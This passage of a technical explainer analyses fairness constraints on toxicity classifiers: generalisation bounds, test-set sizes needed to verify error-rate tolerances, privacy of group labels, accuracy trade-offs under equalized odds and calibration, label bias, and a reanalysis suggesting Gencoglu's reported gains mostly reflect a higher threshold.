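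$$\max_i\,\mathbb{E}\,[g_i(\bar\theta)] \le \frac{\epsilon}{\bar\lambda_1} + G, \qquad G < B\sqrt{\frac{m\ln(10\tilde B/\epsilon)+\ln(2m/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of validation comments, $m$ the number of constraints, and $\epsilon$ the error left by the optimisation. $B$ is the range of values that one comment can contribute to a constraint, and $\tilde B$ bounds the size of its contribution to the loss or any constraint. The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound. When both players use the same data, the corresponding bound grows with the complexity of the network.

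With ten constraints, 10,000 validation comments, $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and both ranges equal to 1, $G$ is about 0.06, or six percentage points. The bound is much weaker for a small group, because each comment's contribution is divided by the group's share of the data. If a group's toxic comments make up 1% of the validation set, $B$ is about 100 and the bound on its FNR exceeds 1, which makes it useless. Like the proxy-Lagrangian's theorem, the guarantee rests on assumptions that neural networks don't meet.

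The researchers therefore tested a simpler version. They compared it with training in which both players used all the data, so both methods had the same total number of examples. The table gives averages over 100 runs on test data. "Excess" is the largest constraint violation in percentage points, and a negative value means the classifier did better than every constraint required.

| | Error, no constraints | Error, shared data | Error, split data | Excess, no constraints | Excess, shared data | Excess, split data |
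|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 14.2% | 17.3% | 19.9% | 30.0 | 2.2 | −0.8 |
| Business listings | 15.6% | 22.2% | 22.1% | 27.8 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| Adult | 15.6% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 7.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| COMPAS | 35.3% | 35.3% | 37.8% | 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

On three of the four datasets, splitting the data clearly reduced the violations but raised the error rate by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. Some of this increase probably comes from fitting the weights on half as much data. On the business listings, neither method met the constraints even on the data used to enforce them, so better generalisation could not have removed all the violations.

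In another test on simulated data, the team varied the network from 5 to 100 hidden units. Splitting helped the largest network most and a linear model least. This suggests that the method suits toxicity classifiers, which tend to be large. Gencoglu set aside 15% of each dataset for validation but used it only to choose a snapshot. Gencoglu could have used the same comments to set the multipliers, although a fresh set would then be better for choosing the snapshot.

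Google's TFCO library supports this method with the function `split_rate_context`. A worked example, notebook.community's *Generalization communities*, reports that splitting reduced the largest test violation from 2.5 percentage points to 0.4 with almost no change in accuracy. However, this is a single run, and the code seems to contain a mistake. It selects each group's low-crime communities by checking for labels below zero, but the labels are 0 and 1. The group constraints therefore appear to apply to no communities, and the result shouldn't count as evidence for the method.

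### How many comments a tolerance requires

Suppose a test set contains 50 toxic comments about some group, and the classifier misses 15 of them. The usual 95% confidence interval for the group's FNR is

$$0.30 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{50}} = 0.30 \pm 0.127.$$

The true FNR could plausibly be from 17% to 43%, a range of about 25 percentage points, whereas Gencoglu's tolerances range from 0.5 to 15 points.

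His test sets contain 15% of each dataset. The table gives the estimated number of toxic comments they include for the group with the fewest, and the resulting margin of error if that group's FNR is 0.30.

| Dataset and group | Toxic test comments | Margin of error | FNR tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, men | 1,000 | 2.8 points | 2 points |
| Tweets, Portuguese | 59 | 11.7 points | 15 points |
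| Wikipedia, 2015–2016 | 140 | 7.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Gab, nationality | 79 | 10.1 points | 10 points |

The margin is smaller than the tolerance only for the tweets. On the Wikipedia data, one more missed comment raises the newer group's FNR by 0.7 points, which is more than the tolerance. A test set of this size can reveal large violations but can't confirm that the classifier meets the limit.

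To get a margin of error $d$ for an error rate $r$, a test set needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, r(1-r)}{d^2}$$

comments of the relevant kind from the group. If the margin equals the tolerance, the test can confirm the limit only when the measured gap is zero. A margin of half the tolerance is more useful, since it can confirm the limit whenever the measured gap is at most half the tolerance. The next table again assumes an FNR of 0.30.

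| Tolerance | Toxic comments for a margin equal to the tolerance | Toxic comments for a margin of half the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 36 | 144 |
| 0.10 | 81 | 323 |
| 0.05 | 323 | 1,291 |
| 0.02 | 2,017 | 8,068 |
| 0.005 | 32,270 | 129,078 |

These numbers apply to each group, so a random test set has to be far larger. Toxic comments from 2015–2016 make up about 1.2% of the Wikipedia data. Checking the tolerance of 0.005 with a margin of half that size would take almost 11 million random comments, but the whole dataset has only 77,972. Checking even the loose tolerance of 0.15 for Portuguese would take about 39,000 random tweets, more than twice as many as in Gencoglu's test set. A site can reduce the labelling work by collecting a larger share of comments from small groups.

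False positive rates are easier to check, because harmless comments are more common and the rates are usually lower. Measuring an FPR of 5% takes less than a quarter as many comments as measuring an FNR of 30% with the same margin of error. However, the calculation covers only one rate at a time. Being 95% confident about both error rates in all five languages at once takes about twice as many comments from each group.

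Other methods require even more data. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the true rate is, and gets 184 examples for a margin of ten percentage points, compared with 81 in the table. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (2020) proposes confidence intervals based on a related inequality and concludes that the datasets researchers use to estimate bias need to be much larger to be a useful diagnostic.

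*Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) measures a classifier's bias by the sample size needed to detect it, so a classifier counts as more biased if a test needs fewer examples. This is a helpful reminder that small biases are hard to detect, but it doesn't measure harm. By the standard formula for comparing two rates, detecting a difference between error rates of 30% and 31% takes about 14 times as many examples as detecting one between 1% and 2%. In both cases, the classifier makes one more mistake per hundred comments for one group than for the other.

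If a group is too small for the chosen tolerance, the site has to collect more data or accept a looser limit. *Wiki Talk Comments Toxicity Prediction* recommends collecting more comments first, because a model constrained on tiny groups is likely to generalise very poorly. Training with a tighter limit leaves some room for error, but the site needs a larger test set to check whether it left enough.

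### Group labels and privacy

Training and audits require group labels, although the finished classifier does not. These labels can raise privacy problems. When groups are defined by the identities a comment mentions, the labels reveal little beyond the comment itself, but labels for an author's race or religion are much more sensitive and rarely available.

LinkedIn has self-reported race or ethnicity for only about 6% of its American members. Osoba and colleagues describe how, to measure fairness despite this gap, the company estimates the probability that a member belongs to each of six categories from their surname and location. It then combines these estimates with the self-reports and computes group averages on encrypted data. The system randomly replaces some self-reports with false ones before using them, so that nobody can be sure of any individual's true answer.

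Estimated group labels can bias measured error rates, but small samples are often the bigger problem. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) simulated estimates of false negative rates with uncertain group membership and found that sampling error outweighed this bias in most scenarios. It predicts that sampling error will dominate for groups that make up less than 1% of a sample.

A trained model can also leak information about the people in its training data. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise during training. Changing one person's record may then multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^\epsilon$, apart from a tiny failure probability. With $\epsilon = 1$ the factor is 2.7, and with $\epsilon = 0.1$ it is 1.1, which is much stronger protection. (This $\epsilon$ is unrelated to the optimisation error above.)

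The standard private training method limits each example's gradient and adds noise to the total. Rate constraints don't fit this method, because the effect of one comment on a group's FPR depends on how many other comments from the group are in the batch. Yaghini, Menart and colleagues (2025), in *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*, solve this by computing a noisy table of predictions for each group at every step. The weight and multiplier updates both use this table, so they incur the privacy loss only once. But the noise doesn't shrink for small groups, so an error of three comments, which hardly matters in a count of 800, is significant in a count of eight.

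The cost in accuracy varied a great deal between their experiments, none of which involved toxic comments:

- **Photographs of celebrities.** A network limited to a gap of ten percentage points between men's and women's rates of positive predictions was 90% accurate with $\epsilon = 1$, compared with 95% without privacy.
- **Heart disease.** At the same accuracy of 87.5%, private training reached an FNR of 60% and non-private training 58%. An ordinary model without constraints was 90% accurate but missed 90% of the cases.
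- **Adult census data.** Accuracy fell from about 85% with $\epsilon = 1$ to 82% with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 80% with $\epsilon = 0.01$. Always predicting the lower income would be right about 76% of the time.

Stronger privacy also made the fairness results less predictable. On the census data, the confidence interval for the gap between groups was about five percentage points wide with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and ten with $\epsilon = 0.01$.

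The limit on each example's gradient can cause constraint violations even without privacy noise. When Yaghini and colleagues required an FNR of zero on the census data, training didn't meet the constraint until they raised the limit to 12.5. At limits of 2 or less, the FNR stayed above 60%. They advise tuning the limit carefully, since a developer could otherwise blame the noise for a failure caused by the limit.

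## Why equal error rates can cost accuracy

Requiring equal error rates across groups can reduce a classifier's accuracy, even with unlimited data and perfect training. Small samples and noisy training can reduce it further.

Let $\Theta$ be the set of all possible weights and $C$ the subset that meets the constraints. Then

$$\min_{\theta\in C} f_L(\theta)\;\ge\;\min_{\theta\in\Theta} f_L(\theta),$$

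because the search on the right covers every network in $C$ and others besides. The two sides are equal only if one of the best unconstrained networks already meets the constraints. At the true optimum, a constraint therefore either leaves the training loss unchanged or raises it.

Constrained classifiers sometimes appear to do better than unconstrained ones on new data. Gencoglu reports that constrained training improved both detection and fairness, and Cotter and colleagues' best constrained network made slightly fewer test errors on COMPAS than the unconstrained one. Any such gain must come from something other than the trade-off described here.

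### Where an apparent gain can come from

The constraint may have moved the classifier to a different operating point, with a different balance of missed toxic comments and wrong flags. Suppose a test set has 1,000 comments, 100 of them toxic. The ordinary classifier catches 50 and wrongly flags 20, while the constrained one catches 65 and wrongly flags 40. The constrained classifier makes more mistakes (75 compared with 70), but its F1 score is higher (0.63 compared with 0.59). Lowering the ordinary classifier's threshold might have had the same effect, so a fair comparison requires tuning both thresholds first.

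A constraint can also act as regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting quirks of the training comments. In that case, the training loss rises while the test loss falls. An ordinary penalty on large weights is easy to try and might help just as much.

Finally, training a neural network doesn't find the true optimum. Runs with different random starting weights end at different losses, and a penalty for unequal error rates may happen to steer training towards a better solution. Repeating training with and without the penalty from several random starts shows whether a gain is larger than this variation.

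### Two groups with different curves

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the recall that a classifier can reach at each false positive rate (FPR) as its threshold changes. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) drew a separate curve for each group to find out how much accuracy is lost when error rates must be equal.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 comments, of which 200 are toxic, and the classifier has two useful settings.

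| | FPR | Recall, A | Mistakes, A | Recall, B | Mistakes, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2% | 60% | 96 | 40% | 136 |
| Lenient | 10% | 85% | 110 | 70% | 140 |

The strict setting makes the fewest mistakes in both groups. It gets 232 of 2,000 decisions wrong in total, an accuracy of 88.4%, but recall differs by 20 percentage points between the groups.

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same false positive rate (FPR) and recall, so their shared point must lie on or below both curves. Group B's curve is lower, so group A must come down to it. The most accurate shared point has an FPR of 2% and a recall of 40%. To put group A there, the site could follow the classifier for 65.5% of the group's comments and disregard the scores of the others, leaving up another 33.8% and flagging the remaining 0.7%. Accuracy falls to 86.4% and group B gains nothing, which is known as levelling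 down.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, found the same pattern in real data. They split each of three datasets on income and reoffending ten ways, and for each split looked for the decision rule with exactly equal error rates that had the largest difference between recall and false positive rate. In all 30 cases, the harder-to-predict group did as well as it could have with its own best threshold, and the whole loss fell on the other group.

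Requiring only equal recall lowers accuracy much less, because the site can raise group B's recall instead. If the site uses the lenient setting for two-thirds of group B's comments, recall there rises to 60% and the FPR to 7.3%. The classifier catches 40 more toxic comments and wrongly flags about 43 more harmless ones, so it makes only about three more mistakes overall. The extra wrong flags all fall on group B, which the accuracy figure doesn't show.

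Hardt and colleagues measured this difference on 301,536 American credit scores, with borrowers divided into four racial groups. A lender that gave loans to the same share of reliable borrowers in every group kept 92.8% of the maximum profit. When it also had to give loans to the same share of defaulters in every group, it kept 80.2%, because it then had to judge every group as poorly as it judged the one whose scores were least informative.

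These calculations allow a different rule for each group. A classifier whose only input is the text can apply different rules to the extent that the text reveals the group, which is easy to infer from identity terms and harder to infer from dialect. Where the classifier can't distinguish the groups, equalising error rates may reduce accuracy more.

### When equality is free

Equalising error rates does not reduce accuracy if the error rates that maximise accuracy are the same for every group. A perfect classifier meets this condition because it makes no errors. However, *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that with finite data no learning procedure can consistently avoid unequal performance between groups, even where a perfect classifier exists.

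Identical ROC curves are not enough. Suppose both groups have group A's curve from the table, but their base rates are 37% and 9.2%. Switching from the strict to the lenient setting catches another 25% of the toxic comments and flags another 8% of the harmless ones. This reduces the number of mistakes only if

$$0.25\,p > 0.08\,(1-p),$$

which means a base rate $p$ above about 24%. The most accurate choice is therefore lenient for one group and strict for the other. Using the strict setting for both adds about 42 mistakes per 2,000 comments if the groups are equally large.

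This loss of accuracy depends on counting every mistake equally. If a site instead maximised the difference between recall and false positive rate in each group, base rates would not affect the best point on each ROC curve, and groups with identical curves would have the same best point.

### The price of a tighter tolerance

The next table returns to the groups with different curves and applies the same tolerance to both kinds of error.

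| Tolerance | Fewest mistakes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points or more | 232 | 88.4% |
| 5 points | 233 | 88.3% |
| 2 points | 236 | 88.2% |
| 1 point | 254 | 87.3% |
| 0 | 272 | 86.4% |

The constraint has no effect when the tolerance is above ten points. Between ten and about two points, the classifier can meet it by moving group B along its own curve, which adds almost as many correct flags as wrong ones. This raises group B's FPR until the gap in FPRs also reaches the tolerance. The classifier then has to give up recall on group A, and each further one-point cut in the tolerance adds about 18 mistakes instead of 0.27. Because the last steps towards equality add the most mistakes in this example, a site should compare the mistakes across the whole range of tolerances before choosing one.

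The Lagrange multiplier measures the slope of such a curve. Write the constraint as $g(\theta) \le \tau$, and let $V(\tau)$ be the lowest loss that meets it. In a convex problem, the best weights also minimise

$$f_L(\theta) + \lambda^*\bigl(g(\theta)-\tau\bigr),$$

where $\lambda^*$ is the multiplier at the optimum, and the minimum of this expression is $V(\tau)$. Any classifier that meets a tighter tolerance $\tau'$ has $g(\theta) \le \tau'$, so its loss is at least

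$$V(\tau) + \lambda^*(\tau - \tau').$$

Tightening the tolerance by one percentage point raises the loss by at least $0.01\lambda^*$. If the multiplier $\lambda^*$ is zero, the constraint does not raise the loss at that tolerance.

Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, use the multiplier to trace the best possible curve for two groups. If the limit applies to the gap in recall, the most accurate classifier flags a comment when its probability of being toxic reaches

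$$\frac{1}{2-\lambda^*/\pi_1} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{1}{2+\lambda^*/\pi_0}.$$

The threshold on the left is for the group with the higher recall. $\pi_1$ is the share of all comments that are toxic and belong to that group, and $\pi_0$ is the share that are toxic and belong to the other group.

Suppose 10,000 comments include 500 toxic ones from the group with the higher recall and 1,000 from the other. With $\lambda^* = 0.02$, the thresholds are 0.625 and 0.455. The site can narrow the gap by another point in two ways:

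- It can stop flagging eight borderline comments in the group with the higher recall. Five of them are toxic and three are harmless, so it makes two more mistakes.
- It can start flagging 22 borderline comments in the other group. Ten are toxic and twelve are harmless, so again it makes two more mistakes.

The adjustment adds the same number of mistakes in either group, $0.02 \times 0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 2$. If it added fewer in one group, the site could reduce total mistakes by making more of the adjustment there.

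Sharma and colleagues estimate the trade-off curve between accuracy and fairness without training a classifier. They use "soft labels", which give the probability that each example is positive. The Wikipedia data record the fraction of raters who called each comment toxic, which could serve as a rough soft label. A developer could then estimate how much of a constrained classifier's loss in accuracy is unavoidable. The method works for constraints that equalize recall or the share of comments flagged across groups, but not for equalized odds.

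For neural networks, the multiplier is a less reliable guide to how much accuracy the limits sacrifice. The argument above holds only for random mixtures of networks, and a single network may lose more accuracy. The proxy-Lagrangian's multipliers also apply to the smooth proxies, so their final values don't measure the accuracy lost to the exact limits. Training at several tolerances and plotting the results takes longer but is more reliable.

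### What different base rates do to precision

In the Wikipedia comments that TensorFlow's tutorial uses, 37% of the comments that contain a term for sexuality are toxic, compared with 9.2% of those that contain a term for race. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2% in both groups.

| | Sexuality | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 37% | 9.2% |
| Share of comments flagged | 30.9% | 9.2% |
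| Precision | 95.9% | 80.2% |

The classifier satisfies equalized odds, but its flags are more reliable for one group than the other. About one flag in 25 is wrong for comments about sexuality, compared with one in five for comments about race. A moderator who learns to trust flags on comments about sexuality will trust flags on comments about race too much.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the general relationship from the definition of precision:

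$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{precision}}{\mathrm{precision}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same precision and FNR but different base rates $p$, their FPRs must differ, unless the classifier catches no toxic comments or never flags a non-toxic one. To reach a precision of 95.9% on the comments about race with the same recall, the classifier would need an FPR of 0.35%.

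Chouldechova studied the COMPAS risk score. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. Both findings can be true because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the data.

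Allowing a small difference between the groups' false positive rates (FPRs) can resolve this conflict when those rates are low. In the Wikipedia example, both groups have the same recall and precision when their FPRs are 2% and 0.35%. The difference is 1.65 percentage points, which is within the three-point tolerance Gencoglu used for comments about men and women. The conflict would remain under a rule that limits the ratio between the rates, because one is nearly six times the other.

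### The conflict with calibration

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a toxicity score can be both calibrated within each group and balanced between groups only if the same share of comments is toxic in both groups or the prediction is perfect. Calibration means that, in each group, 70% of the comments scored 0.7 are toxic, and likewise for other scores. Balance means that toxic comments have the same average score in both groups, and so do harmless comments.

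The proof is short. Let $s_1$ be the average score of toxic comments and $s_0$ that of harmless ones. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so for groups $a$ and $b$

$$p_a = p_a s_1 + (1-p_a)s_0, \qquad p_b = p_b s_1 + (1-p_b)s_0.$$

Subtracting gives $p_a - p_b = (p_a - p_b)(s_1 - s_0)$. If the base rates differ, $s_1 - s_0$ must be 1, so every toxic comment scores 1 and every harmless one scores 0.

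Gencoglu cites this conflict as a reason to avoid very small tolerances, but it doesn't apply directly to his constraints, which apply to decisions at one threshold rather than to average scores. In the Wikipedia example, a classifier could score comments about sexuality 0.96 if it flags them and 0.11 if it doesn't, and use 0.80 and 0.02 for comments about race. These scores are calibrated to within rounding, and the error rates at a threshold of 0.5 are exactly equal. Balance fails because toxic comments average 0.79 when they are about sexuality and 0.65 when they are about race. Equal error rates at one threshold therefore rule out equal precision, but they don't force the scores to be miscalibrated.

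Equalising error rates can reduce accuracy even if a site starts from a calibrated score and adjusts the thresholds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates 20,000 people in two equal groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. Equalising the error rates with a separate threshold for each group lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 72.9% and one group's precision from 68.5% to 53.9%.

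Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can satisfy the conditions approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect. Matsui Smola and Smola give a simple version with explicit numbers. If a calibrated score's averages for toxic and for harmless comments each differ by at most $d$ between the groups, then in each group the average distance between score and label is at most

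$$\frac{d}{|p_a-p_b|}.$$

With base rates of 37% and 9.2% and $d = 0.03$, this limit is 0.11. Giving every comment about sexuality a score of 0.37 would result in an average distance of 0.47, so only a very good classifier could meet the limit. The conflict is therefore serious when base rates differ this much. For the comments about men and women in Civil Comments, the base rates are 15.0% and 13.7%. Even with $d = 0.01$, the limit is 0.77, which excludes no classifier of interest, so the conflict is almost irrelevant for groups like these.

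### A lower bound on the error

Matsui Smola and Smola also prove a lower bound on the error rate of any classifier that satisfies equalized odds exactly. Let $p$ be the overall base rate and $\Delta$ the difference between the shares of comments flagged in the two groups. Then

$$P(\hat{Y}\ne Y)\;\ge\;\min(p,\,1-p)\left(1-\frac{\Delta}{|p_a-p_b|}\right).$$

To see why, note that the share flagged in group $g$ is $\mathrm{FPR} + p_g(\mathrm{recall}-\mathrm{FPR})$. If both error rates are equal across groups, the difference in shares is

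$$\Delta = |p_a-p_b|\cdot|\mathrm{recall}-\mathrm{FPR}|.$$

A classifier with a small $\Delta$ thus flags toxic comments hardly more often than harmless ones, or even less often, and makes many mistakes.

In the Wikipedia example, $\Delta$ is 21.7 percentage points and the base rates differ by 27.8. If the two groups are equally large, $p$ is 23.1%, and the bound is

$$0.231\times\left(1-\frac{0.217}{0.278}\right)\approx 5.1\%.$$

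The classifier's actual error rate is 6.2%. The two figures would match if it made no wrong flags.

The bound gives the minimum error when a site also wants to flag similar shares of both groups. Equal error rates alone don't require any errors, since a perfect classifier has equal error rates and its bound is zero because $\Delta$ equals the difference in base rates. If the site allows the shares flagged to differ by ten percentage points, at least 14.8% of decisions will be wrong. If it allows no difference, the minimum is 23.1%, no better than never flagging anything.

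Tolerances also help here. With a ten-point limit on the difference in shares, recall can exceed the FPR by at most 36 points if both rates must be exactly equal across the groups. *The Pokémon Theorem* also shows that this ceiling rises to 47 points if each rate may differ by three points between the groups, which is still far below the 78 points of the classifier in the example.

### When the labels are wrong

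All these losses in accuracy are real only if the labels are correct. If raters make more mistakes on one group's comments, a constraint can appear to reduce accuracy while actually improving the classifier.

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) analysed decisions such as hiring, where a biased process labels some qualified members of a disadvantaged group as unqualified. The equivalent mistake in toxicity classification is labelling harmless comments in a dialect as toxic. Suppose 1,000 dialect comments fall into two kinds that a classifier can distinguish, and raters label 40% of the harmless ones as toxic.

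| | Look harmless | Look abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Really harmless | 560 | 60 |
| Really toxic | 140 | 240 |
| Labelled harmless | 336 | 36 |
| Labelled toxic | 364 | 264 |

The best rule flags only the comments that look abusive. It makes 200 real mistakes but differs from the labels on 400 comments. Flagging every dialect comment makes 620 real mistakes but differs from the labels on only 372 comments, so ordinary training selects that rule instead.

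Now suppose the other comments have the same true proportions and correct labels, and the site requires equal FPRs. The dialect comments still labelled harmless are a random sample of the truly harmless ones, so the best rule's measured FPR on dialect comments is correct. It is 9.7% (36 out of 372), the same as for other comments. The constraint therefore permits the best rule but forbids flagging every dialect comment while treating other comments normally. Switching from flagging every dialect comment to the best rule lowers accuracy on those comments from 62.8% to 60.0% by the raters' labels, but raises it from 38% to 80% by the correct labels.

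Flagging every comment in both groups would also satisfy the constraint, but it is worthwhile only if dialect comments make up more than about 94% of the data. Sharma and Deshpande (2023) prove in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* that conditions of this kind are necessary and sufficient in Blum and Stangl's model.

A constraint on the FNR has the opposite effect here. The best rule misses 37% of the truly toxic comments in both groups, but when judged by the raters' labels, it appears to miss 58% of those in dialect. Limiting that gap would exclude the best rule unless the tolerance were very loose. Blum and Stangl likewise found that equalized odds recovers the best classifier under a narrower range of conditions than a constraint on one error rate. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) similarly warns that closing a gap measured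 on corrupted labels could widen the real one.

According to *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025), Wick and colleagues argue that the trade-off between accuracy and fairness is a false notion if the test labels are as biased as the training labels. When they simulated fair test labels, accuracy and fairness rose together.

That conclusion depends heavily on what the correct labels would be. Blum and Stangl assume that the true base rates are equal and that raters' mistakes are random within the group, but accept that equal base rates may not be realistic everywhere. If comments about sexuality really are toxic four times as often as comments about race, equal error rates can reduce accuracy even with perfect labels. If raters' mistakes produced much of that difference, the measured loss of accuracy is too high. A site can check this by having well-informed raters relabel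 a random sample from each group and measuring the loss again on that sample.

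## What the experiments on toxicity data found

Gencoglu reports that training under constraints made toxicity classifiers both fairer and slightly better at detecting abuse on four datasets. This is surprising, because a constraint can't lower the best achievable training loss. The constrained classifiers flagged fewer comments, which shrinks the gaps between false positive rates, and his published figures suggest that this explains much of the improvement. A higher threshold could have had the same effect.

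### Four datasets and eight networks

Gencoglu turned each comment into a fixed list of numbers using a multilingual version of sentence-DistilBERT, a small language model that represents the meaning of whole sentences. Training adjusted only a small network on top of it, with layers of 512 and 32 units and an output layer. This keeps the amount of computation low, but it also means that the constraints cannot correct the language model's own weaknesses, such as a poor representation of a Polish insult.

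For each dataset he trained one network without constraints and one with them, using the same settings and the same split of the data (70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing). He kept the snapshot of each network with the highest F1 score on the validation data. He didn't tune the settings because he wanted to compare the two methods rather than build the best detector.

| | Comments | Groups | FNR tolerance | FPR tolerance |
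|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 403,957 | men, women | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Tweets | 107,441 | five languages | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Wikipedia | 77,972 | 2001–2014, 2015–2016 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Gab | 27,665 | religion, race, nationality | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The Wikipedia groups are defined by date because new insults keep appearing, so a classifier trained mostly on old comments might do worse on recent ones.

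### The published results

The next table gives the results on the test data.

| | F1 | MCC | Precision | Recall | FNED | FPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, unconstrained | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.116 |
| Civil Comments, constrained | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.001 | 0.031 |
| Tweets, unconstrained | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 1.293 | 0.488 |
| Tweets, constrained | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 1.316 | 0.263 |
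| Wikipedia, unconstrained | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| Wikipedia, constrained | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Gab, unconstrained | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.236 | 0.968 |
| Gab, constrained | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.228 | 0.644 |

MCC is the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between the labels and the classifier's decisions. If TP and TN are the numbers of correct decisions on toxic and harmless comments, FP the number of wrong flags and FN the number of missed toxic comments, then

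$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

A perfect classifier has an MCC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an MCC close to 0. Gencoglu prefers MCC to accuracy and F1 because they can mislead when most comments are harmless.

The sum of FNED and FPED, which he calls total bias, fell by 78.7% on Civil Comments, 11.3% on the tweets, 94.9% on Wikipedia and 27.5% on Gab. The two largest reductions were on Civil Comments and Wikipedia, which have only two groups each, and he suspects this is because fewer groups have to satisfy the limits. But those two datasets also started with the least bias, so a small drop was a large percentage of it. In absolute terms, total bias fell by 0.331 on Gab, 0.202 on the tweets, 0.116 on Civil Comments and 0.017 on Wikipedia.

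Detection also improved in most groups. The MCC rose in ten of the twelve groups, was almost unchanged for English tweets and fell from 0.473 to 0.412 for Gab posts about nationality. The largest rise was for Portuguese, from 0.230 to 0.335, but the test set has only about 290 Portuguese tweets.

### Fewer flags on every dataset

With the constraints, precision rose and recall fell on all four datasets. On Civil Comments, the unconstrained classifier caught three-quarters of the toxic comments and the constrained one caught less than half.

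The paper's main results don't include the overall FPR, but it follows from precision, recall and the base rate through Chouldechova's formula. On Civil Comments, where 11.4% of comments are toxic, it was

$$\frac{0.114}{0.886}\times\frac{0.61}{0.39}\times 0.75 \approx 15.1\%$$

without constraints and

$$\frac{0.114}{0.886}\times\frac{0.41}{0.59}\times 0.49 \approx 4.4\%$$

with them. The test set has 60,594 comments, so the constrained classifier wrongly flagged about 5,750 fewer harmless comments and missed about 1,800 more toxic ones.

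| | FPR, unconstrained | FPR, constrained | Fall in FPR | Fall in FPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 15.1% | 4.4% | 71% | 73% |
| Tweets | 11.0% | 6.4% | 42% | 46% |
| Wikipedia | 8.0% | 2.0% | 75% | nearly 100% |
| Gab | 11.0% | 4.9% | 55% | 33% |

On Civil Comments and the tweets, FPED fell only slightly more than the FPR. Gaps between rates tend to shrink as all the rates approach zero, so a classifier that simply flagged fewer texts overall would produce roughly the same result.

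On Gab, the overall FPR fell by a larger proportion than FPED. If all three groups had FPRs above the overall rate, the average group's FPR fell from about 43% to 26%, which benefits people who write harmless posts about religion or race. But that average went from about four times the overall rate to more than five times, so the constrained classifier was more unequal when measured by ratio.

### What a higher threshold might have done

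The published figures allow a rough estimate of what would have happened if Gencoglu had raised the unconstrained classifier's threshold instead. Suppose the raw outputs for toxic and harmless comments follow two normal distributions with the same spread. The distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations, is then

$$d = \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{recall}) - \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{FPR}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Moving the threshold changes recall and the FPR but leaves $d$ the same. A classifier that is truly better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones has a larger $d$.

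On Civil Comments, $d$ was 1.71 without constraints and 1.68 with them. The table also gives the estimated recall of the unconstrained classifier with its threshold raised to match the constrained classifier's FPR.

| | $d$, unconstrained | $d$, constrained | Estimated recall, unconstrained with higher threshold | Actual recall, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 1.71 | 1.68 | 50% | 49% |
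| Tweets | 2.03 | 2.04 | 70% | 70% |
| Wikipedia | 2.32 | 2.82 | 61% | 78% |
| Gab | 1.61 | 1.60 | 48% | 48% |

On three of the four datasets, the constrained classifier is almost indistinguishable from an unconstrained one with a higher threshold. The higher threshold is enough to explain the improvements in F1 and MCC on Civil Comments, since the same calculation gives the unconstrained classifier with the higher threshold an F1 of 0.54 and an MCC of 0.49, exactly the same as the constrained classifier's scores.

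The effect of a higher threshold on the gaps between groups can be estimated in a similar way. On Civil Comments, the unconstrained classifier had an FPED of 0.116. If both groups' FPRs were equally far above the overall rate, each would be 5.8 percentage points above it. Suppose that outputs for harmless comments in these groups are also normally distributed, but shifted slightly upwards. Raising the threshold until the overall FPR is 4.4% would then reduce FPED to about 0.050. The constrained classifier reached 0.031, so the higher threshold could account for about three-quarters of the reduction. On Gab, the estimated FPED is 0.68 and the constrained classifier reached 0.644, which leaves little of the reduction to attribute to the constraints.

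These are only estimates, because real scores don't follow normal curves exactly. The two operating points on Civil Comments are far apart, so a differently shaped curve could change the result by several points. But because the match is close on three datasets, a shift in the operating point is the most likely explanation for the changes in recall and precision on those datasets.

### Did the constraints act as regularisation?

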